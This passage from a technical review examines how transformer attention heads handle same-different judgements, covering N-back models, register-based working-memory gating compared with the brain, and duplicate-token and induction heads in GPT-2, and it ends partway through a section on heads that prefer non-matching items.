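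Averaging over match and non-match trials would hide this strategy. With the usual mix of trials, excluding lures, the head that attends away still gives the target an average weight of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for each of the other two items. An averaged attention map would therefore show a bright line at the target position.

### What trained one-layer models do

Gong and Zhang proposed the first account of how such models fail. For each N, they trained 50 models with one layer and one head, using 800 sequences for each task. At the start of training, the models spread their attention almost evenly over the letters. Over ten passes through the data, attention gathered on the target, the letter N places back, sooner for queries early in the sequence than for later ones. Accuracy at each position rose with the attention weight on the target. As N increased, accuracy fell and the total entropy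 of the attention weights rose. Gong and Zhang concluded that the models learn the task by attending to the N-back position, and that more dispersed attention might explain why they get worse at higher N.

These correlations could have other explanations. Target weight and accuracy both increase during training, so they would be correlated even if something else improved the answers. Similarly, a change of strategy could raise the entropy without making the head any worse at distinguishing positions. In the worked example, the match trial has an entropy of 0.37 nats if the head attends towards the match and 1.02 nats if it attends away from it, although the position term is the same.

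Gong later tested the account on 300 new one-layer models, 50 for each N from 1 to 6, which saw fresh sequences at every training step. Their sensitivity fell from a d' of 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. With a neutral threshold, these values correspond to about 91% and 86% correct on both kinds of trial. Gong then edited the attention weights of these models and of 420 variants that differed in width, amount of training data or weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The edits had the following effects:

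| Change to the trained attention | d' after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 2.70 at N = 1, 2.18 at N = 6 |
| Fixed split between the query item and the target | Within 0.07 of zero at every N |
| Content term removed | Within 0.04 of zero |
| Position term removed | −0.28 to −0.03 |
| Only the model's own weights on the query item and the target kept | 0.63 at N = 1, 1.32 at N = 6 |
| Scores sharpened with τ = 0.67 | 2.20 at N = 1 |

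The fixed split gives the readout exactly the two letters it should compare, yet the models perform at chance. The additivity argument shows that no linear readout could do better, so the failure isn't just a matter of the readout having adapted to the original weights. Removing the position term also destroys performance, because a head that responds only to equal letters can't tell the target from a copy elsewhere.

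The last two edits show that the weight on other letters is useful. When Gong kept only the weights on the query item and the target, the false-alarm rate at N = 1 rose from 0.03 to 0.67, probably because the weight on other positions normally pulls the readout towards "non-match" on non-match trials. Sharpening the scores, which reduces the weight on other letters, lowered d' for every N from 1 to 5 and raised it by at most 0.06 at N = 6. If that weight were only noise, reducing it should have helped.

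Performance depended more on how attention changed between trial types. Across the 300 models, the size of the difference in target weight between match and non-match trials had a rank correlation of 0.62 with d'. The models were trained on six different tasks, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between tasks.

The direction of the change depended strongly on N. At N = 1, every model attended more to the target when it matched. At N = 4, 48% did, and at N = 6 only 18% did, while the rest attended away from the matching letter. Gong and Zhang described a strategy in which a good model puts as much weight as possible on the target. That description therefore fits the 1-back models better than most of the 6-back models.

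### Does softmax dispersion explain the decline?

Gong and Zhang's account appeals to a real property of softmax. If the target's score exceeds each of K other scores by at least Δ, its weight is at least

1 / (1 + K e^(−Δ))

To guarantee a weight of 1 − ε against K other items, the margin has to be at least log(K(1 − ε)/ε). A weight of 0.90 requires a margin of about 2.9 against two other items, 5.3 against 23 (the number of other positions available at the last letter of a 24-letter sequence), and 10.5 against 3,999.

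Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that trained transformers cannot keep meeting this requirement as inputs grow. A model with a finite vocabulary and fixed parameters can produce scores only within a limited range. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no item among n can get a weight above e^δ/n at the normal temperature, so every weight approaches zero as n increases. The researchers trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It attended sharply to that item in sets of this size, but its weights became nearly uniform in much larger sets.

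The same researchers measured an average score range of 5.69 across heads in Gemma 2B, an open language model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. A head with that range can give any one token at most about 7% of its weight at that length, compared with 93% if there were only 24 letters. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reports that, according to earlier analyses, preventing dispersion requires scores to sharpen at a rate of log n, where n is the number of tokens, or √(log n) in some settings with normally distributed scores. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) uses the scores themselves to derive a scale that marks the transition from diffuse to concentrated attention.

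Dispersion depends on the number of items, though, and that number hardly changes with N. At the 20th letter, a head has the same 20 positions to divide its weight between in a 1-back task as in a 6-back task. For dispersion to explain the decline, higher N would have to make the target harder to distinguish from its neighbours. Gong measured this with the position margin:

δ_P = p(N) − p(N ± 1)

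When two earlier items are the same letter, the one next to the target position gets e^(−δ_P) times as much attention weight as the one at the target position. If poor precision caused the decline, the margin should shrink as N grows, and models with larger margins should make fewer false alarms on lures.

Neither prediction held. The average margin was 4.5 at N = 1, rose to 6.7 at N = 5 and fell to 3.6 at N = 6. Even at 3.6, the neighbour gets less than 3% of the weight of an identical letter at the target position. Across the 300 models, the margin barely correlated with false alarms on lures (−0.03) or with d' (−0.05).

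The lack of a correlation with lure errors is the weaker piece of evidence, because the softmax denominator can compensate for the margin. In the worked example, the margin is 1, so the lure would get 37% of the weight of an identical target beside it. But the lure trial has no identical target, so the lure competes only with lower scores and gets a weight of 0.67, which is 73% of the 0.91 that the target gets on the match trial. This problem doesn't affect the other piece of evidence, that the margin doesn't shrink steadily as N increases.

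Gong changed how the layer normalises its weights by replacing softmax with either sigmoid attention, which sets each weight independently, or attention restricted to the few highest scores. Both raised d' and flattened its decline. Scalable softmax, which sharpens attention as the input gets longer, did not. Competition between positions therefore seems to matter, even though dispersion over longer inputs cannot be the problem. Sigmoid attention may also help because its weights don't have to sum to 1. The total weight can therefore rise on a match, and a linear readout can detect this even if all the values are the same.

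d' also falls in some networks without softmax. In a selective state-space model, which carries a running summary of the sequence and updates it according to each input, d' fell from 8.2 to 2.9 as N increased, even with 512 numbers in the summary. It also fell in linear attention, which drops the softmax. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, kept its d' at 7.9 or above at every N with a 512-number summary, but fell from 8.2 to 1.8 with a 32-number summary. The decline in the small attention model therefore has no single established cause. Gong attributes it to the way attention responds to content, but the experiments don't show why that response gets less useful, or changes direction, as N grows.

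### How a second layer removes the limit

With two layers, a transformer can find the target and compare it in separate steps. For the stream t–d–m–d, one solution works as follows:

1. A head in the first layer uses only the position term and puts nearly all of its weight on the item two places back.
2. The head copies that letter's identity into the residual stream at the query item's position, which now contains both the current d and the copied d.
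3. A feed-forward block or a second attention layer tests whether the two letters at this position are equal.

The first step doesn't depend on what the letter is, so a lure attracts no extra weight. Precise attention carried no information in the one-layer model, but this step requires it. If the first-layer head gives the target's position a score 8 points above each of the 23 others, it puts more than 99% of its weight there.

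The third step requires an operation that isn't additive. For two bits x and y, a feed-forward block can compute

max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, used this kind of comparison to build a transformer that tests whether the two halves of a bit string are identical. At each position in the second half, the first layer fetches the corresponding bit from the first half and its feed-forward block compares the two. The second layer then checks whether any pair differs. For 101 followed by 111, the comparisons give 0, 1 and 0, so the halves are unequal.

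Gong's small models had no feed-forward blocks, so their second attention layer had to make the comparison. It can take the query vector from the current letter and the key vector from the letter copied to the same position. The position's attention score for itself is then high only if the two letters are the same. The comparison no longer depends on how much the first item stood out among competitors that vary with N.

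The position code, the information about order that the model adds to its vectors or attention scores, has to let a first-layer head select a distance of exactly N. Gong trained two-layer models with several codes and obtained the following results for N = 1 to 6:

| Position code | How it represents order | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | A trained vector for each position | 6.4–7.2 |
| Sinusoidal | A fixed pattern of waves for each position | 5.4–5.8 |
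| Rotary | Queries and keys rotated by an angle that depends on position | 4.5–5.9 |
| ALiBi or no code | A penalty that grows with distance, or no explicit information | 1.3–1.8 |

With the first three codes, d' no longer declined as N grew. Their lowest d', 4.5, corresponds to almost 99% correct with a neutral threshold. A single two-layer model trained on all values of N, with a cue indicating which one applied, reached a d' of 7.7 to 7.8 at each. Gong and Zhang had already found that most of their variants with more layers or heads exceeded 95% accuracy, though accuracy fell slightly as N grew.

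ALiBi fails because its penalty always gives more weight to the nearer of two items with the same content. In a 3-back task, a first-layer head can't give more weight to the item three places back than to the one two places back without using their content. Gong expected this to cause problems only for N above 1, but the models also failed at N = 1. One possible reason is that the query item can attend to itself, at a distance of zero, so the letter before it isn't the nearest item either.

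The fixed distance makes this retrieval easier than some other copying tasks. When a model reproduces a string after reading it, the distance back to the next symbol depends on the string's length. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that no one-layer transformer whose position code depends only on distance can do this for all binary strings of up to five symbols, while two layers with rotary codes can copy much longer ones. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer model must be exponentially larger than a two-layer model to find the last earlier copy of the current token and output the token that followed it.

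A two-layer model can also compare items in its first layer and use the result in its second. In Chen and Zou's trained two-layer models, repeated letters attended to each other in the first layer (the first two positions in AAB and the last two in ABB). The second layer could then classify the pattern regardless of the particular letters. When models had to recognise a pattern and then retrieve the answer attached to an earlier example of it, two-layer models performed at chance and three-layer models solved the task. Chen and Zou proved that three layers are enough for this task, but they did not prove that two layers are insufficient.

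Two layers are enough for N-back in practice as well as in theory. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to perform working-memory tasks perfectly. Yet they found that pretrained language models, which have many more layers, still make errors on these tasks.

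## How does a head pick the right item when items are stored under names?

A head can find the target in an N-back task with a position term alone, but not in the reference-back task, where the symbol last stored under a given register name may be one step back or nine. Soni and colleagues found that small transformers can learn to look up the symbol by register name, but did so only when their training data required it. The key vectors mark which symbols count as stored and under which register, and the query vector specifies the register to search.

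### The task and its best shortcut

Traylor and colleagues, in the first version of the study, illustrate the task with this sequence:

| Step | Input | Held in the named register | Answer | Registers 0 and 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store Reg0 Sym5 | Sym4 | different | Sym5, Sym3 |
| 2 | Store Reg1 Sym3 | Sym3 | same | Sym5, Sym3 |
| 3 | Ignore Reg1 Sym4 | Sym3 | different | Sym5, Sym3 |
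| 4 | Ignore Reg0 Sym5 | Sym5 | same | Sym5, Sym3 |

The comparison comes before the update, even though the instruction comes first in the text. At step 1, the model has to compare Sym5 with the old content of register 0 before Sym5 replaces it. The model does not see the starting contents, so this example does not determine the first two answers. The test sequences must supply that information somehow, since some models answered every test item correctly.

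Soni and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes over 100,000 sequences of ten steps each. The models learned only from their errors on the "same" and "different" tokens. Each model has two layers with two heads per layer, and no feed-forward blocks. A final linear layer turns the vector at the current symbol into a prediction.

The best shortcut the researchers tried is to answer "same" whenever any earlier step stored the current symbol in the same register, which gives 80% accuracy. This rule can't miss a true match, because an earlier step must have stored the matching symbol there. All its errors are therefore false "same" answers. Since about two thirds of the correct answers are "different", the rule gets about 30% of those steps wrong. To do better, a model has to find the latest symbol in the register instead of any earlier symbol that matches.

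### What each layer does

In one model with perfect test accuracy, the first layer gathers the instruction and the register name at the symbol's position, so the vector there represents a whole step, such as "Store, Reg1, Sym3". This is the earliest position at which a model with a causal mask can combine all three parts. In this layer, 85.8% of the attention stays within the step and 14.2% goes to other steps.

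The second layer uses these combined vectors to find the target. It works from the position of the current symbol, where the model predicts its answer. Its attention divides as follows:

| Where the second layer's attention goes | Share |
|---|---|
| The step that last stored a symbol in the named register | 70.2% |
| All Store steps | 86.8% |
| All Ignore steps | 0.4% |
| All steps with the named register | 92.5% |
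| All steps with the other register | 3.3% |

For comparison, uniform attention at the tenth step would give each complete earlier step about 10%. The categories overlap, so the shares don't add up to 100%. If all the shares are averages over the same test items, Store steps other than the target get 86.8 − 70.2 = 16.6% of the attention. At most 3.3% can go to steps with the other register, so at least 13% goes to non-target Store steps with the right register. These could be earlier steps whose symbols were later replaced, or the current step itself when its instruction is Store.

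A head that looks up a register by name must also favor the latest symbol when several have been stored there. The models add a position vector to each token, so the keys could give later steps higher scores. Soni and colleagues did not isolate this part of the score.

### Changing the keys or the query alone

These averages don't prove that the instruction and the register name direct the attention. Soni and colleagues tested this with path patching. Their main example begins with Store Reg0 Sym5, Store Reg1 Sym3 and Store Reg1 Sym4. The fourth step is Ignore Reg1 Sym4, and the correct answer is "same". They then made these changes:

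| Change to the sequence | Vectors replaced | Main target of attention | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Sym4 at step 3 | same |
| Step 3: Store becomes Ignore | Keys of step 3 | No longer step 3 | different |
| Step 3: Reg1 becomes Reg0 | Keys of step 3 | Sym3 at step 2 | different |
| Step 2: Reg1 becomes Reg0 | Keys of step 2 | Sym4 at step 3 | same |
| Step 4: Reg1 becomes Reg0 | Query at step 4 | Sym5 at step 1 | different |
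| As above, and step 1: Sym5 becomes Sym4 | Query at step 4, keys of step 1 | Step 1 | same |

Marking step 3 as ignored, or moving it to the other register, makes the model use the symbol that register 1 held before. Moving step 2 has no effect, because step 3 has replaced its symbol. Changing the register name in the query moves the attention to the symbol stored under the new name. On the test set, these patches changed the prediction as expected every time. Before the query patches, 74.1% of the attention was on the original target.

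The researchers describe these results as input and output gating, terms from research on human working memory. An input gate controls whether an item enters memory and at which address, and an output gate controls which stored item the system reads. In the transformer, the keys act as the input gate and the queries act as the output gate.

Soni and colleagues report that patching the keys alone has a different effect from patching the queries alone, so the two carry different information. This division might still seem artificial because an attention score always depends on a key and a query together, but they reply that the same holds in the brain, where nothing can leave memory without first entering it. The input gate is still not a gate in the ordinary sense, because an ignored symbol remains in the model's input and only its key keeps the second layer from reading it.

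Patching a different instruction or symbol into the query did not change where the head attended. The head therefore picks its target by register, and a lure, such as the same symbol under the other register, gets no noticeable extra attention because of its symbol. In the pretrained language models that Gong tested on N-back, by contrast, the top heads seem to pick items whose letters match.

N-back has no register names, so this difference may come from the task as much as from the models. Language models may not rely on names even when a text provides them. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways a model could answer a question like "What does Jill have?" after reading "Pete has the key and Jill has the map". A positional mechanism retrieves the second object because Jill is in the second pair. A lexical mechanism finds the pair that contains the name Jill, much as the small transformers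 find a register. A reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the word "map", which an earlier part of the model must already have retrieved.

### Where the comparison could take place

After a head locates the target, the model must still determine whether it equals the current symbol, and these models have no feed-forward block to compare them. As in the one-layer models, a linear readout can't separate matches from non-matches if the attention weights don't depend on the symbols. A model with perfect accuracy must therefore have an attention weight, in at least one of the two layers, that does. The simplest candidate is a weight that changes when the two symbols are equal. Yet the published averages describe a head whose attention depends on the instruction and the register name, and neither version of the study reports attention separately for "same" and "different" answers.

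An average of 70% is compatible with a large change of this kind. With two "different" answers for every "same", the target could get 90% of the attention when it matches and 60% when it doesn't, or 50% and 80%. If each unit of attention to the target adds 1 to the evidence for "same" and each unit elsewhere subtracts 1, the first pair gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for a match and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for a non-match, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. In this example, the head selects the target by register on every trial, and equality only changes how much weight the target gets.

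The reported share covers both heads in the layer, so one head could instead find the register while the other compares symbols. The first layer could also contribute, since it puts 14.2% of its attention on other steps and might put more of that on steps with an equal symbol.

The finding that the current symbol doesn't affect the query is compatible with all of this, because Soni and colleagues patched only what the first-layer heads add to the query. The patch leaves in place the current symbol's own token vector, which reaches the second layer directly through the residual stream. The keys also contain information about the stored symbols, so the attention score can still include a content term.

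The last two rows of the patching table suggest that it does. In both, the query is for register 0. The last row adds only one change, taking the keys of step 1 from a sequence with Sym4 there instead of Sym5, and the prediction changes from "different" to "same". Keys affect a head's output only through the attention weights. If the researchers left the value vectors unchanged, as their description implies, the weights must have carried the result of the comparison. However, this is a single illustrated case, and the published heat map shows attention as shades of purple, without numbers.

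Two tests on the same model could settle the question. One would record each head's weight on the target separately for "same" and "different" answers. The other would fix the weights at their averages for each arrangement of instructions and registers, so that they no longer respond to the symbols. If the comparison happens in the weights, accuracy should collapse, as it did when Gong fixed the weights of one-layer N-back models.

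### Do all successful models work this way?

Soni and colleagues trained 20 more models that differed only in their random starting values. Five answered every test item correctly. The other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%, with a mean of 97.72%. The researchers then ran two patching tests on all 20 models. The input test changes Store to Ignore in the target's keys, and the output test changes the register name in the query.

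Three of the five perfect models reached 100% on both tests less than halfway through training. Many of the less accurate models failed them, with scores as low as 49%. Models that are more accurate on the main task therefore tend to do better on the tests, but a model can answer at least 94% of the items correctly and still do badly on them. Such a model must be doing something better than the 80% shortcut. It might combine several shortcuts, or it might keep the relevant information in vectors that the tests do not change. Soni and colleagues leave open what these models learn.

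In many of the models, the training loss fell sharply at about the same time as the scores on both tests rose. The researchers interpret this as the point where a model suddenly learns to gate. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found similar jumps in a larger, 12-layer transformer. Their model reads 16 lines of assignments, such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and must then give the value of one variable. This can require following up to four assignments, while other chains serve as distractors.

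That model first learned only that the answer is a number, which gave an accuracy of about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to pick numbers from the first two lines, where the answers to long chains often appear. In a second jump, the model learned to follow the chains, and accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%. The researchers traced how the number moved from one assignment to the next by changing the number at the start of a chain and patching the resulting vectors into the original run.

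The finished model still used the shortcut for many programs whose answer was on the first line, moving the number straight to the end of the program instead of along the chain. A transformer can therefore use a general lookup and an old shortcut side by side. If some of the reference-back models do the same, their middling test scores could reflect a mixture of methods. Wu, Geiger and Millière did not study same-different judgements, so their experiment bears only on how a model finds a named item.

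### When the training task does not require names

To find out whether any transformer would develop this mechanism, Soni and colleagues trained models on two easier versions of the task. In both, each register has its own set of symbols. Sym7, for instance, might appear only with register 0, so the symbol itself reveals the register. The versions differ in how they treat ignored symbols:

- In the ignore-separated version, ignored symbols come from a further set of their own. A model can learn to disregard those symbols and never needs to read the instruction.
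- In the ignore-integrated version, ignored symbols come from the same sets as stored ones. The model has to distinguish Store from Ignore, but it still doesn't need the register name.

The results matched these demands. Models trained on the ignore-separated version did poorly on both patching tests, and those trained on the ignore-integrated version passed the input test but not the output test. All the models had the same architecture, so attention layers do not develop this form of gating automatically.

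These models may have a way of selecting a register even if they score low on the output test. The test changes a name that they never needed to read. They could still find the right register by using the set that the current symbol belongs to, which the test would not detect.

### New pairings and a third register

A model that treats the register name and the symbol as separate pieces of information should also cope with combinations that it has never seen. The researchers withheld some symbols from one register or the other during training, and then tested the models on sequences that mixed familiar and new pairings:

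| Training data | Accuracy on new pairings | Accuracy on familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of symbols withheld from a register | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 60% of symbols withheld from a register | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Separate symbols, ignore-integrated | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Separate symbols, ignore-separated | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The second row addresses the possibility that the first group might do better simply because it has seen more pairings. With 5% of symbols withheld, each register still appears with 49 symbols in training, compared with 25 in the ignore-integrated version. Withholding 60% reduces the number to 35, and accuracy on new pairings remains far above that of either control. The match isn't exact, since 35 is still more than 25. But these models also saw many symbols under both names, which the controls did not, and that experience should encourage a model to treat name and symbol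 separately.

The ignore-separated models did worse on familiar pairings than on new ones. Soni and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised their training data and that unfamiliar elements in a sequence disrupted them even on familiar steps, but do not explain why new pairings were easier.

All of these tests used symbols the models knew from training. The honeybees in the transfer experiments had to judge stimuli they had never encountered, which is a stricter test of whether a learner has the concept of sameness. A model's vector for a new symbol would be untrained, and the researchers leave tests with new symbols to future work.

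Adding a third register lowered the final accuracy to 95.4%, and training for twice as long changed it little. Since the model doesn't have to hold anything in memory, Soni and colleagues attribute the drop to credit assignment, the problem of working out during training which of several decisions led to a correct answer. With more registers, a model has to learn both to store each symbol under the right name and to look it up under the same name, and each skill is useful only if the other works.

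Pretraining results suggest that the models were large enough to handle three registers. Models with the same architecture that had first learned the two-register task exceeded 95% on the three-register task within the first few epochs. The architecture could therefore support a good solution, and the difficulty was in finding it. Pretraining on a version with separate symbols helped much less. The comparison used 22 random starts for each condition.

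### How close is the parallel with the brain?

This work draws on a model of the brain called PBWM (prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory). In PBWM, groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex serve as memory addresses. The basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, open and close the gates to these addresses, and dopamine signals reinforce the gating decisions that lead to correct responses.

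Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank explain how the model would handle a trial in their human version of the task. Memory holds the letter O and the symbol %. An X then appears in a red frame, which means it should replace O. The input gate admits X to the address for letters. The output gate selects O and ignores %. A third gate, the response gate, compares O with X and selects the answer "different". Soni and colleagues identify counterparts of the first two gates in the transformer, but not of the response gate, which makes the same-different judgement.

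Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank found signs of all three in people. Participants responded more slowly when a trial required a switch between updating and maintaining, between letters and symbols, or between the answers "same" and "different". Each kind of switch also had its own pattern of electrical brain activity, and the three patterns partly overlapped in time. The transformer study has no comparable measure of timing, so the parallel is based on what information the system selects and under which training conditions.

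The control experiments are the best evidence for the parallel with the brain. Earlier simulations found that gating clearly helps brain-like networks when registers share symbols, but helps much less when each register has its own. Transformers develop gating under the same conditions, although nobody designed them to resemble the brain. Another result fits the parallel less well, because the transformers generally scored lower on the input test than on the output test, whereas experiments with people suggest that output gating is harder to learn.

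*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) argues that the brain, like a transformer, may keep separate representations for finding a memory and for its content. Soni and colleagues accept this comparison for episodic memory, which retains large numbers of past experiences, but argue that working memory must also use only the current content of each register, without interference from older contents, however similar they are.

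Researchers dispute the role of the basal ganglia in human gating. PBWM predicts that the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, becomes active when the gate to memory opens. A brain-imaging study by Nir-Cohen and colleagues found this activity. Trutti, Sjoerds and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*, later used a stronger scanner on people doing the original reference-back task, which has one register, and did not find it. In their analysis, the data were about five times as likely if the striatum was inactive when the gate opened as if it was active.

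They did find moderate evidence of striatal activity when a new item replaced an old one, so they suggest that the basal ganglia may help update memory, or keep it ready for updating, without controlling the gate itself. Their measure of gate opening is also an imperfect test of PBWM. It compares trials on which people switch from maintaining to updating with trials on which they continue updating, but on half of the switch trials the new letter is the same as the old one, so nothing new has to enter memory.

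## Which heads look for an item identical to the current one?

In the reference-back models, the second layer finds the target by its register name. Other heads attend to an earlier item because it is identical to the current one, or to the item right after that match. Language models develop such heads by learning to predict text, in which names and phrases often recur, so a model may already have them before it is given a same-different task.

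### Duplicate-token heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". One can find the right answer by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences.

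The researchers used path patching backwards from the answer to identify 26 heads that are mostly responsible for it. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0 (layer and head number, both counted from 0), put most of their weight on the first "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the weight that later heads put on "John". Those later heads put an average of 0.59 of their weight on "Mary" and copy the name.

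A duplicate-token head could pass on which item occurs twice, or where the earlier copy stands. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by patching in activity from sentences with other names or another name order. When they patched the four intermediate heads, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" was approximately

LD = 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. Reversing only the position gives a predicted value of −1.32, which means the model should prefer "John". The measured value was also negative (−0.99). The duplicate-token heads and two induction heads that detect the same repetition mainly supply the position signal. Reversing the position in their output had at least 88% of the effect of patching the intermediate heads, while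 changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8%.

The position signal seems to be relative, since a longer opening before the first name made no difference. An N-back model would also need the distance to the matching item to reject a lure, but these sentences never require GPT-2 small to compare that distance with a fixed N.

The matching also works outside such sentences. Wang and colleagues fed the model 100 random tokens twice in a row and measured the weight from each token in the second half to its copy 100 places back. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three of the model's 144 heads on this measure. Head 0.10, which also attends to the earlier "John" but more diffusely, did not stand out in this test. In ordinary web text, it attends to duplicates only over short distances.

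The researchers also used the mechanism to predict errors. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

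They did not check whether the query and key matrices of the duplicate-token heads detect equal tokens. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) partly checks this for head 3.0 by splitting its matrices into simpler components. The components that contribute most to the attention between the two copies of "John" respond mainly to "John" tokens, and ablating them greatly reduced that attention. One component of the head's output responds to repeated tokens in general. The head may therefore use specialised components to match particular tokens and then produce a similar output for any repeated token, but a single name is weak evidence for this.

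*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) argues that some heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models belong to a separate class, which it calls Bloom filter heads after a data structure for membership tests. These heads respond to whether the current token has appeared before, without predicting what comes next. This signal could distinguish a match from a plain non-match in the N-back task, but a lure would trigger it too.

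Later layers can use a detected match in opposite ways. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same kind of circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for questions about coloured objects. In one example, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then must answer what colour the pencil is. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "pencil" to the first. The match marks the object whose colour the model needs, whereas in the name task it marks the word to avoid. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, so strong attention to a matching item doesn't show whether the match counts for or against an answer.

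### Induction heads

An induction head uses a match to predict what comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by its behaviour on a random sequence that repeats. The head attends to the token that followed the current token last time, and it makes that token more likely as the next one. In the sequence A B C A, it predicts B in two steps:

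1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that item's identity. The position of B now also contains the information "preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current A with the copied predecessor at each position. It finds A at B's position, puts its weight there and copies B.

If a matching predecessor adds 4 points to the attention score and every other score is 0, the final A divides its weight as follows:

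| Position | Item | Copied predecessor | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.02 |

The weight goes to B, the item after the match. B's identity barely affects the score, but it determines what the head copies. A duplicate-token head would instead put its weight on the earlier A at position 1. It would also need to suppress the score for position 4, the current item, because every item is identical to itself.

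This difference affects how researchers should measure attention. In the 2-back stream t–d–m–d, an induction head at the last d puts its weight on m. A researcher who counts only the weight on the matching letter would miss this head, and one who sees the weight on m might conclude that the head attends to m because it is the most recent letter. Wang and colleagues therefore scored the two types separately on their repeated random sequences, using the weight 100 places back for duplicate-token heads and 99 places back for induction heads. In the sentences about Mary and John, the two induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", and their output gives later heads the information that "John" is a repeat.

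The first step is necessary because an ordinary key describes only its own position. Olsson and colleagues tested this by building models in which each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's. One-layer models of this kind became much better at using earlier text, an improvement that ordinary models show only with at least two layers. GPT-2 may also use another route, in which an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. A duplicate-token head could perform the first step of this route. However, Wang and colleagues found no heads with a significant effect on the queries of the two induction heads in GPT-2 small.

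The two-step account describes small models well but not completely. In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis replaced the attention scores in two-layer models with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost when the previous-token head was missing. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

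Longer matches also get more weight in larger models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 7-billion-parameter model, a token that follows a two-token match gets more than twice the attention of one that follows a single-token match. This comparison divides each weight by the head's average at the same distance, so a preference for recent tokens can't explain the difference.

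Several heads can share the first step. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a model in which one head puts most of its weight on the previous token and several others also give it a substantial share. It traces this behaviour to a pair of query and key components that act across heads. Researchers who ablate only the most obvious previous-token head could therefore underestimate how much the model relies on this step.

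### When induction heads form and where they fail

Geerts and colleagues observed induction heads forming in two-layer transformers that learned to judge order. Each sequence gives seven new images a hidden ranking and shows the pairs that are adjacent in that ranking, in both orders, each followed by a label for which image ranks higher. The model must then label one of these pairs again, which it can do by finding the identical pair and copying the label after it.

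After about 12,000 training steps, the loss dropped abruptly. At the same time, the induction strength of every second-layer head rose sharply, meaning that the heads began to put more weight on the relevant example than on the others.

Whether a head's induction strength predicted its importance depended on which other heads remained. When Geerts and colleagues removed one head at a time, only removing head 4 made much difference, even though its induction strength was low. When they kept only head 4 and one other head, the model did better the stronger the other head's induction was. The strong heads can apparently stand in for one another, but not for head 4. The researchers suggest that head 4 routes essential information, but they do not identify that information.

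The same models failed when no identical pair was available. They did not infer, for example, that B ranks above D when B ranks above C and C above D. They were above chance on unseen pairs only if a pair included the highest or lowest image, which has the same label in every pair. Models that had first learned linear regression did infer the missing relations, and their attention was diffuse, with no sign of induction heads. Searching for an identical item is therefore one of several strategies that this architecture can learn, and it does not help when the query has no match.

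### Heads that prefer non-matching items

A head's score can also fall when two items match, as it did in most of Gong's one-layer 6-back models. In *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, Kawata and Suzuki (2026) found that some heads attended more to matching items while others in the same layer attended more to non-matching ones. Their input contains 5,000 tokens, each with a number and a tag of +1 or −1. A final query token gives one of the two tags, and the model must estimate a quantity that depends only on the numbers with that tag. The model has one attention layer with four heads.

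About half of the tokens have each tag, so uniform attention would give every token a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The trained heads gave the following average weights per token, in units of 10⁻⁴:

| Head | Same tag as the query | Opposite tag | Share of weight on the same tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 49% |
| 1 | Nearly 0 | 4.00 | Nearly 0% |
| 2 | 4.00 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 4.00 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 100% |
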